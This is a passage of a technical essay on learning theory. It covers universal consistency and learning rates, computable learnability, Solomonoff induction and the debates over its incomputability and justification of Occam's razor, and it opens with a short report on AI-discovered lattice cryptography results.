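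On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers with results about these lattice problems, found by a research version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards, and the other three support the security of such systems. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. It also needs a quantum computer, so it does not refute an assumption about ordinary computers.

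In a separate draft from August 2026, Daniel Simon claims a fast quantum algorithm for a problem with known links to Learning With Errors. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that several of its central proofs are only sketches. More results may follow, since the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Parekh's *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (2026), reports that AI companies have privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. None of the published results gives an efficient lattice algorithm for ordinary computers, so the hardness results for learning still stand, though their assumptions remain unproved.

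A learner may need much less time when the conditions are easier. Servedio's survey gives the example of learning rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or …", with polynomially many terms over n features. If the inputs can have any distribution, the best known algorithm takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the time falls to about n^(log n), and a learner that can also ask for the labels of inputs it chooses needs only polynomial time.

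### Dropping the common deadline

Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some learners are universally consistent, meaning that for every source of independent examples, their expected error tends to the lowest that any classifier could achieve as the sample grows. His theorem covers k-nearest-neighbour rules for points in a space of any finite dimension, provided that k grows without limit as the sample size n grows but k/n shrinks to zero. Setting k to √n meets both conditions, so with 10,000 examples the rule classifies a point by a vote among its 100 nearest neighbours. If the labels contain no noise, a rule that uses only the single nearest neighbour also reaches the lowest possible error in the limit.

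As k grows, the vote averages out the noise, and as k/n shrinks, the k neighbours come from an ever smaller region. The theorem does not assume that nearby points have similar labels. Any measurable classifier agrees with a continuous function except on a set of points whose probability can be made as small as we like. These exceptional points have limited influence because each point can be among the k nearest neighbours of only a limited number of others, at most 2k on a line.

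The rule eventually does well on every source, but we can't say in advance how many examples it will need. Luc Devroye and others proved that for any learner and any function R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a source without noise on which the learner's expected error after n examples is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. For example, R(n) could be 1/ln ln n, which is still about 0.18 when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

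One can build such a source by spreading the probability over infinitely many points, so thinly that all but the n heaviest still have total probability 2R(n), and labelling the points by coin tosses. A sample of n examples contains at most n distinct points, so the learner must guess the labels of points with total probability at least 2R(n). On average over the labellings, half of these guesses are wrong, so the expected error is at least R(n). A further step finds a single labelling that works for infinitely many n.

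Slow-rate theorems rule out forecasting how quickly a learner's error will fall, but a user can still measure a classifier's error after training. With 20,000 fresh examples, the user can be 99 per cent confident that the true error is no more than 1.1 percentage points above the measured error. If the error is too high, consistency gives no indication of how much more data the learner needs.

### The possible speeds

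Narrower classes can have a guaranteed learning speed. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, in the realizable case, the best guaranteed error for any class with at least three classifiers either falls exponentially with the sample size n, falls in proportion to 1/n, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. The constants in these rates may depend on the source.

Two guessing games determine which case applies. In the first, an opponent names a point, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. After each round, some classifier in H must be consistent with all the opponent's declarations so far. An infinite Littlestone tree is a plan that lets the opponent continue forever, whatever the learner guesses. Cut-offs on the real line have such a tree, because the opponent can always name the midpoint of the gap where the cut-off could still lie. Cut-offs at whole numbers do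 not, because once two points have different labels, only finitely many possible cut-offs lie between them. In the second game, the opponent names one point, then two at once, then three, and so on. An infinite VCL tree is a stronger plan for this game, in which every combination of labels in each round is consistent with some classifier in H that also fits the earlier declarations.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the result to noisy data. There are four possible rates for the excess over the best error in H, and the same trees determine which one applies.

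| Class | Example | Best rate without noise | Best rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Rules such as "warm and not sour" | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | Cut-offs at whole numbers | Exponential | As close to exponential as we like |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | Cut-offs on the real line | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n, by no fixed margin |
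| Infinite VCL tree | All functions on an infinite domain | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

A class can be learned exponentially fast without being PAC learnable. Divide the whole numbers into blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let H contain every classifier that answers 1 only within a single block. H shatters each block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But if a learner answers 1 only for numbers it has seen with that label, its expected error falls exponentially on any fixed source. Suppose the source uses a block of 1,000 equally likely numbers, half of them labelled 1. The expected error is about 45 per cent after 100 examples and 0.002 per cent after 10,000. PAC learning fails here only because its definition allows the source to be chosen after the sample size, so there can be a larger block for each larger sample.

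Empirical risk minimisation is good enough for PAC learning, but it can do worse than other learners by this standard. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* finds that the method has only three possible rates on noisy data, and the near-exponential rate is not among them.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

Stone's theorem assumes independent examples from an unchanging source. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) drops that assumption and lets the inputs follow any random process, with labels given by a fixed but unknown function. A learner is universally consistent for a process if its long-run average loss tends to zero whatever that function is.

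Some processes make learning impossible. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, every input is new, and earlier labels don't help predict later ones. Hanneke therefore asks for a learner that succeeds on every process where some learner succeeds, and calls it optimistically universal. Anyone who sets out to learn already assumes that learning is possible, so the learner may as well rely on that assumption.

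Whether universal learning is possible depends on what the learner sees after training. An inductive learner receives n labelled examples and does not change its classifier afterwards. A self-adaptive learner gets no more labels after training but can revise its classifier as new inputs arrive. An online learner sees the correct label after every prediction.

For bounded losses, inductive and self-adaptive learning are possible for the same processes. A process qualifies if, for every sequence of nested sets of inputs that shrinks to the empty set, the long-run share of time it spends in those sets shrinks to zero on average. All stationary processes qualify, as do many others. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on do not, because the sets "k and above" shrink to the empty set as k grows, but the process eventually stays in each of them.

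Hanneke proved that an optimistically universal self-adaptive learner exists, but that no inductive one does if the inputs come from an uncountable space such as the real line. Each suitable process has an inductive rule that works for it, but no single rule works for them all. After training, an inductive learner may have several candidate classifiers left that disagree on some inputs. A rule made for one process can take into account how often those inputs will come up, and a self-adaptive learner can watch for them, but a general inductive rule can do neither.

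Online learning is possible on more processes than inductive learning. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. An online learner that memorises labels makes at most one mistake per number, or 1,414 in the first million rounds. An inductive learner that stops learning after those rounds has no information about the label of any later number.

*Open Problem* (Hanneke 2021) offered $5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal online learner exists. *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard 2022) proved that one does. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule is not such a learner, because a few bad examples can be the nearest neighbour repeatedly. Suppose the first input is 0, with the label 1, and the next are 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on, all with the label 0. Each new input is closer to 0 than to any other earlier input, so the rule mislabels every one of them.

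Blanchard's variant deletes an example once it has been the nearest neighbour twice. It makes just two mistakes on this sequence. The sequence only illustrates the ordinary rule's weakness, since no learner could succeed on every labelling of these inputs. Blanchard proved the weakness by constructing a random process on which universal learning is possible but the ordinary rule fails.

Blanchard also identified exactly which processes permit online learning. However we divide the input space into countably many regions, the number of regions the process has visited must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Blanchard and Jaillet (2022) showed in *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses* that for bounded losses and most ordinary kinds of label, the same condition is enough even if an adversary chooses the labels. Learning then means that, in the long run, the learner's average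 loss is no higher than that of any fixed prediction function.

If losses have no upper limit, the theory becomes almost trivial. One mistake on a rare input can outweigh everything else, so learning is possible only if the process visits finitely many points, in which case memorising them is enough.

No statistical test can reliably determine whether a process permits universal learning. Hanneke concludes that its possibility has to remain an assumption.

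Restricting the target functions can make a universal learner harder to find. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, show that cut-offs on the real line can be learned online under every process, but that no single learner succeeds under every process. A learner that knew the next million inputs in advance would face at most 1,000,001 possible labellings. If it always predicted the label given by most of the labellings consistent with what it had seen, it would make at most 19 mistakes. But for any deterministic learner fixed beforehand, some sequence of inputs keeps halving the interval that could contain the cut-off and makes the learner wrong every time. When any function can be the target, no learner can succeed on such sequences, so a universal learner doesn't have to. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online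 Learning* (2026) gives a condition for every process to be learnable when there are more than two labels.

### Learners that a computer can run

So far a learner could be any mathematical function, including one that no program can compute. If both the learner and its classifiers must be computable, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees PAC learnability. Sterkenburg's *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) gives a counterexample.

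*Find a witness or shatter* (2023) found the right replacement for the VC dimension, called the effective VC dimension. It is finite if, for some k, a program can take any k + 1 inputs and output a labelling of them that no classifier in the class produces. A finite VC dimension guarantees that such labellings exist, but not that a program can find them. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, proved a similar result for any finite number of labels.

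*Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) studies learners that must make only finitely many mistakes against an opponent who can keep changing the target, as long as the labels so far fit some classifier in the class. If a program can list the class and one limit on the number of mistakes holds for all sequences, a computable learner always exists, but without a common limit there may be none. The opponent can follow a function outside the class as long as some member of the class matches it on each finite stretch, and this function may be uncomputable even if every member of the class is computable.

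Noise can also make computable learning impossible. A computable learner that works on clean data may run forever when no classifier in the class fits the labels. Kalociński and Steifer construct a class that is computably learnable without noise but not with it. No program can list the classifiers in this class. If a program can list a class's classifiers, and the class is computably learnable without noise, then it is also computably learnable with noise. Kalociński and Steifer think programs can list the classifiers in every class of practical relevance.

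## Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction drops the requirement that a computer can run the learner. This lets it cover every source of data that a computer could simulate, even if the source changes over time and its outputs depend on one another. Ray Solomonoff circulated the idea in a 1960 report and published it in 1964. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi describes Kolmogorov complexity as a by-product of this work.

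Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a binary sequence from the bits so far. It uses a Bayesian mixture over an infinite list of hypotheses, but a list of three is enough to show how it works.

### A mixture of three hypotheses

Suppose we give weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that every bit is 1, 1/4 to the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 1, and 1/8 to the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. We reserve the remaining 1/8 for hypotheses we might add later, so for now it adds nothing to the probability of either bit. We find the mixture's probability for a sequence by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gives that sequence and adding the results.

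| Sequence | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Mixture | Loss on the latest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.8125 | 0.30 bits |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0313 | 0.5313 | 0.61 bits |
| 111 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.5156 | 0.04 bits |
| 1111 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.5078 | 0.02 bits |

After 111, the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.5078/0.5156, or about 0.985. Averaging the hypotheses' forecasts with posterior weights gives the same answer. The all-ones hypothesis now has about 97 per cent of the weight and the coin has 3 per cent, so the average is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985.

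The total loss on 1111 is 0.98 bits. Most of it comes from the second bit, which rules out the alternating hypothesis. We could also have found the total directly, because the four conditional probabilities multiply to 0.5078, and −log₂ 0.5078 is 0.98.

### Dominance

Write ξ(x) for the mixture's probability of a sequence x, and μ(x) for the probability that one of its hypotheses gives to x. If that hypothesis has weight w, then

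ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x),

because ξ(x) is a sum that includes w·μ(x), and none of the other terms is negative. This property is dominance. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log₂ μ(x) is the hypothesis's total log loss. The mixture's regret relative to the hypothesis is therefore at most log₂(1/w) for every x, regardless of its length. In the example, this bound is one bit for the all-ones hypothesis, two for the alternating one and three for the coin. If the sequence starts with 0, only the coin hypothesis gives it nonzero probability, and the mixture's total loss is exactly three bits more than the coin's.

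The argument also works for an infinite list, as long as the weights sum to at most 1. If we halve all the existing weights to make room for a million new hypotheses, the bound on regret relative to each old hypothesis rises by only one bit.

Sterkenburg points out that a limit on total loss does not guarantee that the mixture's forecasts will converge to the correct bits whenever some hypothesis's forecasts do.

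### Random programs

Solomonoff used a universal machine to define both the hypotheses and their weights. Suppose we feed the machine a stream of coin flips as its program. The universal probability M(x) is the probability that its output then begins with x. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x. The sum leaves out any program that would still print x if we cut bits off its end.

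Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs larger weights, and Rathmanner and Hutter explain how this can follow from treating programs equally. They start with equal weights for all programs of some great length, such as 100 bits. Of these, 2⁹⁰ begin with a given 10-bit program that ignores whatever follows it, and 2⁸⁰ begin with a given 20-bit program of the same kind. The shorter program therefore has 1,024 times the weight.

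The machine must be monotone, meaning that it reads its input and writes its output from left to right, without erasing anything, so it can keep reading coin flips while it prints. One short program copies the rest of its input to the output. If this program is c bits long, it adds 2^(−c) × 2^(−n) to the probability of every sequence of n bits, which is what a fair coin with weight 2^(−c) would add. Other programs turn the flips into the output of a biased coin or a more complicated random process. A deterministic machine can therefore cover random sources as well as fixed sequences.

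A machine that can print every sequence is not necessarily universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a machine that copies its input. It can print anything, but it gives a row of n zeros a probability of only 2^(−n), while a machine that always prints zeros gives the same row a probability of 1. The ratio between these probabilities grows with n, so no fixed weight can make up for it. A universal machine avoids this problem because it can simulate the zero-printing machine after reading a fixed number of bits.

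If the universal machine needs a prefix of k bits to imitate any machine V, then M(x) is at least 2^(−k) times the probability that V prints x from coin flips. M therefore dominates V, and M's regret relative to V is at most k bits.

Suppose the best forecasting rule for some sequence takes a program of 1,000 bits. M's total loss is then at most 1,000 bits more than that rule's, which over a million bits of data is at most 0.001 bits per symbol. Over the first 500 bits the guarantee is worthless, since a fifty-fifty forecast would lose only 500 bits in total.

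### Programs that stall

The 1964 paper proposed several prediction methods. One was a mixture of all computable probability distributions, and Solomonoff noted that this mixture is not itself computable. The definition based on random programs was not fully rigorous until Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made it precise in a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin and in a 1971 dissertation.

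The difficulty is that a program can print a few bits and then stall. For example, a machine might print a 1 and then read one bit of input. If the bit is 0, the machine prints 1s forever, and if it is 1, the machine loops forever without printing anything more. When a coin flip determines the input bit, the output always begins with 1, begins with 11 half the time, and never begins with 10. The probabilities of 11 and 10 should add up to the probability of 1, but they add up to only half of it, because the output stops after one bit the other half of the time.

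Levin solved this by using semi-measures, which can lose probability as a string is extended. A probability distribution satisfies ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1), where x0 and x1 are the two ways to continue x, but a semi-measure only has to satisfy ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

We can't exclude the programs that leak, because no algorithm can identify them, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Levin therefore kept every semi-measure that a program can approximate from below. For M(x), such a program runs all possible inputs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total each time a new input of length ℓ produces x. The total never falls and approaches M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is.

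This larger class has an advantage over the class of computable distributions. No program can list exactly the computable distributions, but a program can list all of Levin's semi-measures, and a suitable mixture of everything on the list is itself on the list. According to a theorem that Sterkenburg describes, the mixtures we can form in this way are the same functions as those we get by feeding coin flips to universal machines. (The forecasts are ratios of these probabilities and are harder to approximate, so the method remains incomputable.)

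The meaning of the leak is less clear, and Wyeth and Hutter discuss two readings. The missing probability could be a real chance that the sequence ends, or it could be a defect in the predictor, in which case it might belong to any continuation. Sterkenburg objects to the first reading, arguing that if binary sequences can encode any prediction problem, they can also encode the end of the data. He regards semi-measures mainly as a formal device for getting a class that contains its own mixture. Solomonoff described a version that rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they sum to 1.

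### The convergence theorem

Suppose the source is a K-bit program that prints one fixed sequence. The program predicts every symbol with certainty, so its log loss is zero and M's total log loss is at most K bits. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less. Always predicting the symbol to which M gives the higher probability therefore leads to at most K errors, even if the sequence never ends. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a looser limit of about 1.4K.

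For a random source μ, the question is how far M's forecasts are from the true probabilities. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Dominance limits M's expected regret relative to μ to K(μ) bits, up to a constant, or K(μ) ln 2 in units of natural logarithms. This expected regret is a sum with one term for each step, and by a standard result (Pinsker's inequality) each term is at least twice the expected squared error of M's forecast. It follows that

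expected total squared error ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant,

where the error at each step is the difference between M's probability of a 1, after rescaling, and the true one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the theorem with this factor of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Solomonoff proved the first result of this kind 14 years after the original paper, according to Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

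For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347, ignoring the constant. A forecast that is off by more than 10 percentage points adds at least 0.01 to the total, so we expect at most about 35,000 such forecasts in an endless sequence. The theorem doesn't specify when they will occur, but because the expected total is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability 1. Vitányi and Li (1999), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive convergence with probability 1 differently, but also rely on dominance.

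### What the method assumes

The theorem holds for every computable source. M can learn a source whose behaviour depends on its entire history, whereas Stone's theorem about nearest neighbours requires independent examples from an unchanging source. Rathmanner and Hutter mention a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π, which people would find very hard to recognise. M is called universal mainly because it is reliable, in the sense defined earlier, for computable sources.

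Solomonoff induction still assumes that the source is computable. As with any prediction rule, there is a sequence on which M loses at least one bit at every step. No program can print this sequence, because M would learn to predict any sequence that a program could print.

M can predict some uncomputable sources well. The bias of a coin can be any number between 0 and 1, and nearly all of these numbers are uncomputable. But Laplace's rule of succession is a short program, and over n flips it loses at most log₂(n + 1) bits more than a forecaster who knows the bias, which is about 20 bits for a million flips. M loses at most a fixed number of bits more than Laplace's rule, so its average excess loss per flip shrinks to zero.

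Rathmanner and Hutter base their view that natural sources are computable on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that follows definite instructions. Sterkenburg replies that a claim about everything nature can do would be much bolder than this thesis. The regret bound holds whether or not natural sources are computable.

### Predicting only some of the bits

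Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that classification is a form of sequence prediction also needs qualification. We can write a classification problem as a sequence of object descriptions, each followed by its label. But the convergence theorem bounds the error in terms of the complexity of the whole source, including the process that supplies the objects.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic source of films is very complex, so the theorem guarantees very little. They prove a better bound for this situation. If the correct rule has a k-bit program that runs within a fixed time limit, the total squared error on the labels is at most on the order of k³, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for any sequence of objects, even an uncomputable one.

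The sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite even if the correct label is always 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with the question of whether the sun will always rise. After a million sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a probability of only about 1/2 to the sun rising on all of the next million days, and zero to it rising forever. M, however, gives some weight from the start to an endless run of sunrises, so its probability that the run will never end approaches 1 as the record grows.

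Suppose that a black box supplies one extra bit of information each day. For some sequences of extra bits, M's probability that the sun will fail to rise the next day still tends to zero, but so slowly that the daily probabilities add up to infinity. When M receives those bits one day at a time, its daily predictions together imply that the sun is certain to fail to rise eventually. These sequences are uncomputable, and the set of them has probability zero under every computable distribution, so they don't contradict the convergence theorem. A variant of M that takes the extra bits as inputs instead of predicting them avoids the problem.

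### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Rathmanner and Hutter see the method as combining two old principles. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and the mixture does this by giving every computable hypothesis a positive weight. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest theory, and the mixture applies it through the weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of program length. Because this preference comes from treating all programs of the same length equally, they call it "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor".

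Sterkenburg finds a more ambitious argument implied in many writings on the subject. Solomonoff's predictors favour simple sequences and provably converge to the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. If the argument worked, it would justify Occam's razor without assuming that the world is simple.

His objection is that simplicity plays no part in the proof. The convergence theorem depends on dominance, which only requires each hypothesis to have a positive weight. If we swapped the weights of the all-ones hypothesis and the coin in the three-hypothesis example, the limit on regret would rise from one bit to three for all-ones and fall from three to one for the coin, but the mixture would still learn either. The weights affect how fast it learns, but they don't need to favour simple hypotheses for it to learn reliably.

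Sterkenburg also argues that the reasoning is circular, in that "we got out what we put in". By the theorem about mixtures, the predictors that favour short programs are exactly the mixtures of all Levin's semi-measures. Using such a mixture means assuming that the source is one of those semi-measures, and the proof that the mixture is reliable relies on the same assumption.

Two technical results support the objection. First, Sterkenburg notes that the class of predictors stays the same if we feed the machine flips of a biased coin instead of a fair one, even though a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. Second, some semi-measures dominate all the others although no universal machine generates them from coin flips. Young describes one that gives each possible first bit a probability of exactly 1/2. A universal machine can't do that, because some of its programs never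 print anything. This semi-measure has the same kind of guarantee without the link to program length.

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any other reasonable prior gives roughly the same bounds as the simple weights, or weaker ones. This is a good reason to use the simple weights, but it again relies on dominance, since they are never smaller than a fixed fraction of any rival weights that a program can approximate from below. Any prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must also favor simplicity to some extent. The weights sum to at most 1, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and nearly all of the complex ones must have tiny weights. This follows from the limit on the sum and is not evidence that the world is simple.

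So Sterkenburg is right about the proof itself, but he leaves room for a reply. The premises of every mathematical proof contain its conclusion, and a proof can still be useful if it turns one assumption into another that we find more plausible. Someone who finds "the source is simple" more natural than "the source is computable" might learn something from the connection. But this requires program length to be a natural measure of simplicity, and program length depends on the choice of universal machine.

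## Incomputability and the choice of machine

No program can compute the forecasts of Solomonoff induction, and the forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders of the method reply that programs can approximate the forecasts, and that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Each reply is somewhat persuasive, but it is hard to rely on both at once.

### Putnam's argument

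In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that there could be no universal learning machine. He was responding to Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly any body of evidence confirms any prediction. Putnam thought that an adequate formula would have to be computable and would have to detect every computable pattern eventually, and he proved that no formula can meet both requirements.

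The proof uses the same kind of bad sequence as before, which always continues with a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. If the predictor is computable, a program can work out each forecast and so print the sequence. The predictor therefore never learns a sequence that is itself computable. (Some programs only approximate their probabilities and so can't always recognise an exact tie. We can still choose bits with a probability of at most 0.51, which is enough.)

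For Laplace's rule of succession, the sequence is 010101… if we choose 0 whenever there is a tie. The first bit is a tie, so it is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. That produces another tie, so the third bit is 0, and the sequence keeps alternating. Mixing the rule half and half with the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 0, would let it learn this sequence. But the same recipe applied to the mixture gives 10010101…, which the mixture never learns.

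Therefore no computable predictor is reliable for all computable sequences. Solomonoff's M is reliable for all of them, so it can't be computable.

Carnap responded to Putnam by restricting the laws that a learner must be able to discover, as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam had given the example of a sequence whose items are red at the prime-numbered positions. Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam thought that scientists could discover the prime-number law, so a reconstruction of their methods should be able to discover it too. Carnap's restriction avoids Putnam's proof, because a computable predictor can learn every deterministic pattern of the kind Carnap allowed,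 but such a predictor is not universal in Putnam's sense.

Putnam believed that another method escaped his own argument. A scientist could keep a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed, and always predict with the earliest one that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientist will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, following a 1994 analysis by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, replies that this only moves the difficulty to the supply of hypotheses. If a program supplies them, the program and the scientist's rule together form a computable predictor, to which Putnam's proof applies. If the supply includes every computable hypothesis, no program can produce it. A Bayesian mixture would do just as well with the same outside supply of hypotheses, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Putnam's method to Carnap's.

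### Gold's limit

E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 which classes of computable functions a machine can identify from examples. He was motivated partly by how children learn language, according to a survey by Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles. In Gold's setting, the learner outputs a program after each new item of data. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always outputs the same correct program.

Eventually settling on a program that generates a sequence is easier than predicting the sequence. Suppose a computable yes-or-no predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on a sequence. After each bit, a learner can name the program that prints the data through the predictor's latest mistake and then follows the predictor's guesses. After the predictor's last mistake, the learner's program is correct and never changes.

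No computable learner can identify every computable sequence. Suppose one could, and consider its guess after a finite amount of data. The data could continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever. These are different computable sequences, so the guess is wrong for at least one of them, and on that one the learner must eventually change it. We try both continuations in parallel, keep whichever first produces a change, and repeat from there. This procedure computes a sequence on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contrasts this style of proof, which constructs for each computable learner a sequence it fails to identify, with the probability bounds behind PAC learning.

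Some classes of sequences can be identified but not predicted. If all programs are numbered, a sequence is called self-describing when it starts with k 1s and a 0, and program k prints the whole sequence. A learner can identify such a sequence by waiting for the first 0 and naming program k. But *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* shows that no computable predictor eventually predicts every such sequence correctly. A predictor must always give an answer, but if it ran program k on data that were not self-describing, it might wait forever.

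Belot also reports Bārzdiņš's theorem that a single computable predictor can learn every sequence in a set exactly when some program can list a collection of computable sequences that includes the set. This condition is equivalent to the sequences in the set sharing a limit on computing time. For example, a single computable predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes at most 2ⁿ steps to compute. Putnam's recipe still produces a sequence that this predictor fails to learn, but that sequence takes longer to compute than this limit allows.

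### Semi-computable measures

Levin's semi-measures, which programs can approximate from below, looked like a way around Putnam's argument. M belongs to this class and dominates its other members, so if the semi-measures were the possible prediction methods, M would predict about as well as any of them.

A forecast, however, is a ratio of two values of M, and our estimates of both keep rising as we run more programs. Suppose the programs found so far give the data x a probability of 0.0010, of which 0.0009 comes from programs that print 1 next, so the forecast for 1 is 90 per cent. If we then find a program of weight 0.0010 that prints x followed by 0, the forecast drops to 45 per cent, and a later program could raise it again.

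*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. The forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that some program produces a series of estimates that converges to the right value, but the estimates can move in either direction and we never know how close they are. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop whenever we like for a preliminary answer.

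Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof, again based on Putnam's. Suppose we could approximate M's forecasts from below. Build a sequence by adding 0s until the approximation shows that M gives the next 0 a probability above 1/2. This must happen, because M learns the sequence of endless 0s. Then add a 1 and repeat the process. The result is a computable sequence on which M favours the wrong bit infinitely often. But M learns every computable sequence, so the approximation can't exist.

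If every limit-computable forecaster counts as a possible method, M would have to match all of them, and it doesn't. For each limit-computable forecaster, Putnam's recipe produces a limit-computable sequence that defeats it, and a forecaster with that sequence built in is also limit-computable. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems into levels, where programs at each level can consult an oracle that solves the halting problem for the level below. The same argument applies at every level, so no level has a forecaster that matches all the others on it.

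Limit-computability is also of little use to a forecaster with a deadline, who has to stop at some point and announce a number. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and fails on some computable sequence. If no program can make that decision, the forecaster still cannot obtain the forecasts.

Changing M to count only programs that print forever, leaving out those that stall, prevents the loss of probability but makes the incomputability worse. Leike and Hutter prove that for at least one universal machine this variant is not even limit-computable, because determining whether a program prints forever is harder than determining whether it prints a given string. They require any ideal method to be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary computer could not otherwise approximate it. In Sterkenburg's view, anyone willing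 to drop that requirement could more simply mix all the computable probability distributions and avoid semi-measures.

### Better predictors, but no best one

The repaired version of Laplace's rule was better than the original at learning one sequence. Belot proves that every computable predictor has a computable rival that is better in a stronger sense. Here the predictors give a yes-or-no guess for each bit and succeed on a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes.

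Take any such predictor and a computable sequence on which it fails. The rival counts its own mistakes, copying the original predictor when the count is even and following the extra sequence when it is odd. Suppose the original eventually predicts some data perfectly. The rival can't make mistakes forever on the same data, because each mistake it makes while following the extra sequence sends it back to the original, which eventually stops making mistakes. The same reasoning applies if the data are the extra sequence. The rival therefore succeeds wherever the original does, and on at least one more sequence. The rival can be improved on in the same way, so there is no best predictor. Putnam had already concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

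Belot's second result concerns a predictor's "evil twin", his term for the predictor that always makes the opposite guess. For example, "same as yesterday" succeeds on sequences that eventually become all 0s or all 1s, while its twin, "opposite of yesterday", succeeds on sequences that eventually alternate. A predictor and its twin never succeed on the same sequence, because the twin is wrong whenever the original is right. Both of Belot's results still hold if success allows infinitely many mistakes, provided that the share of guesses that are wrong shrinks to zero.

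Unlike the no-free-lunch averages, these theorems need no weights on learning situations. Belot also uses a game to compare how common success and failure are without weights. Two players take turns extending a sequence by as many bits as they like, and the second player wants a given computable predictor to fail. She can always win by adding, on each turn, one bit that the predictor gets wrong. If the predictor is allowed a vanishing share of mistakes, she can add as many wrong bits as there are bits so far, so that at least half of its guesses are wrong after each of her turns. In this sense failure is far more common than success, even among computable sequences, since a program could play either strategy. But the second player controls half the turns, so we can infer little from the game about how often a predictor will fail on data that nobody chose to defeat it.

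### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The invariance theorem is the usual answer to worries about the choice of machine. Write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on two universal machines, U and V. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because putting an interpreter that makes U behave like V in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U, longer by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction. The total losses of the two Solomonoff predictors likewise differ by at most a constant number of bits on any data.

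The constant can be as large as we like. Let M_U be the Solomonoff prior for U, and let z be a sequence of a million bits such that M_U gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2. Define V as a machine that prints z and then 0s forever if its first input bit is 0, and runs the rest of its input on U if the first bit is 1. V is universal because it can do anything U can do with one extra bit of input.

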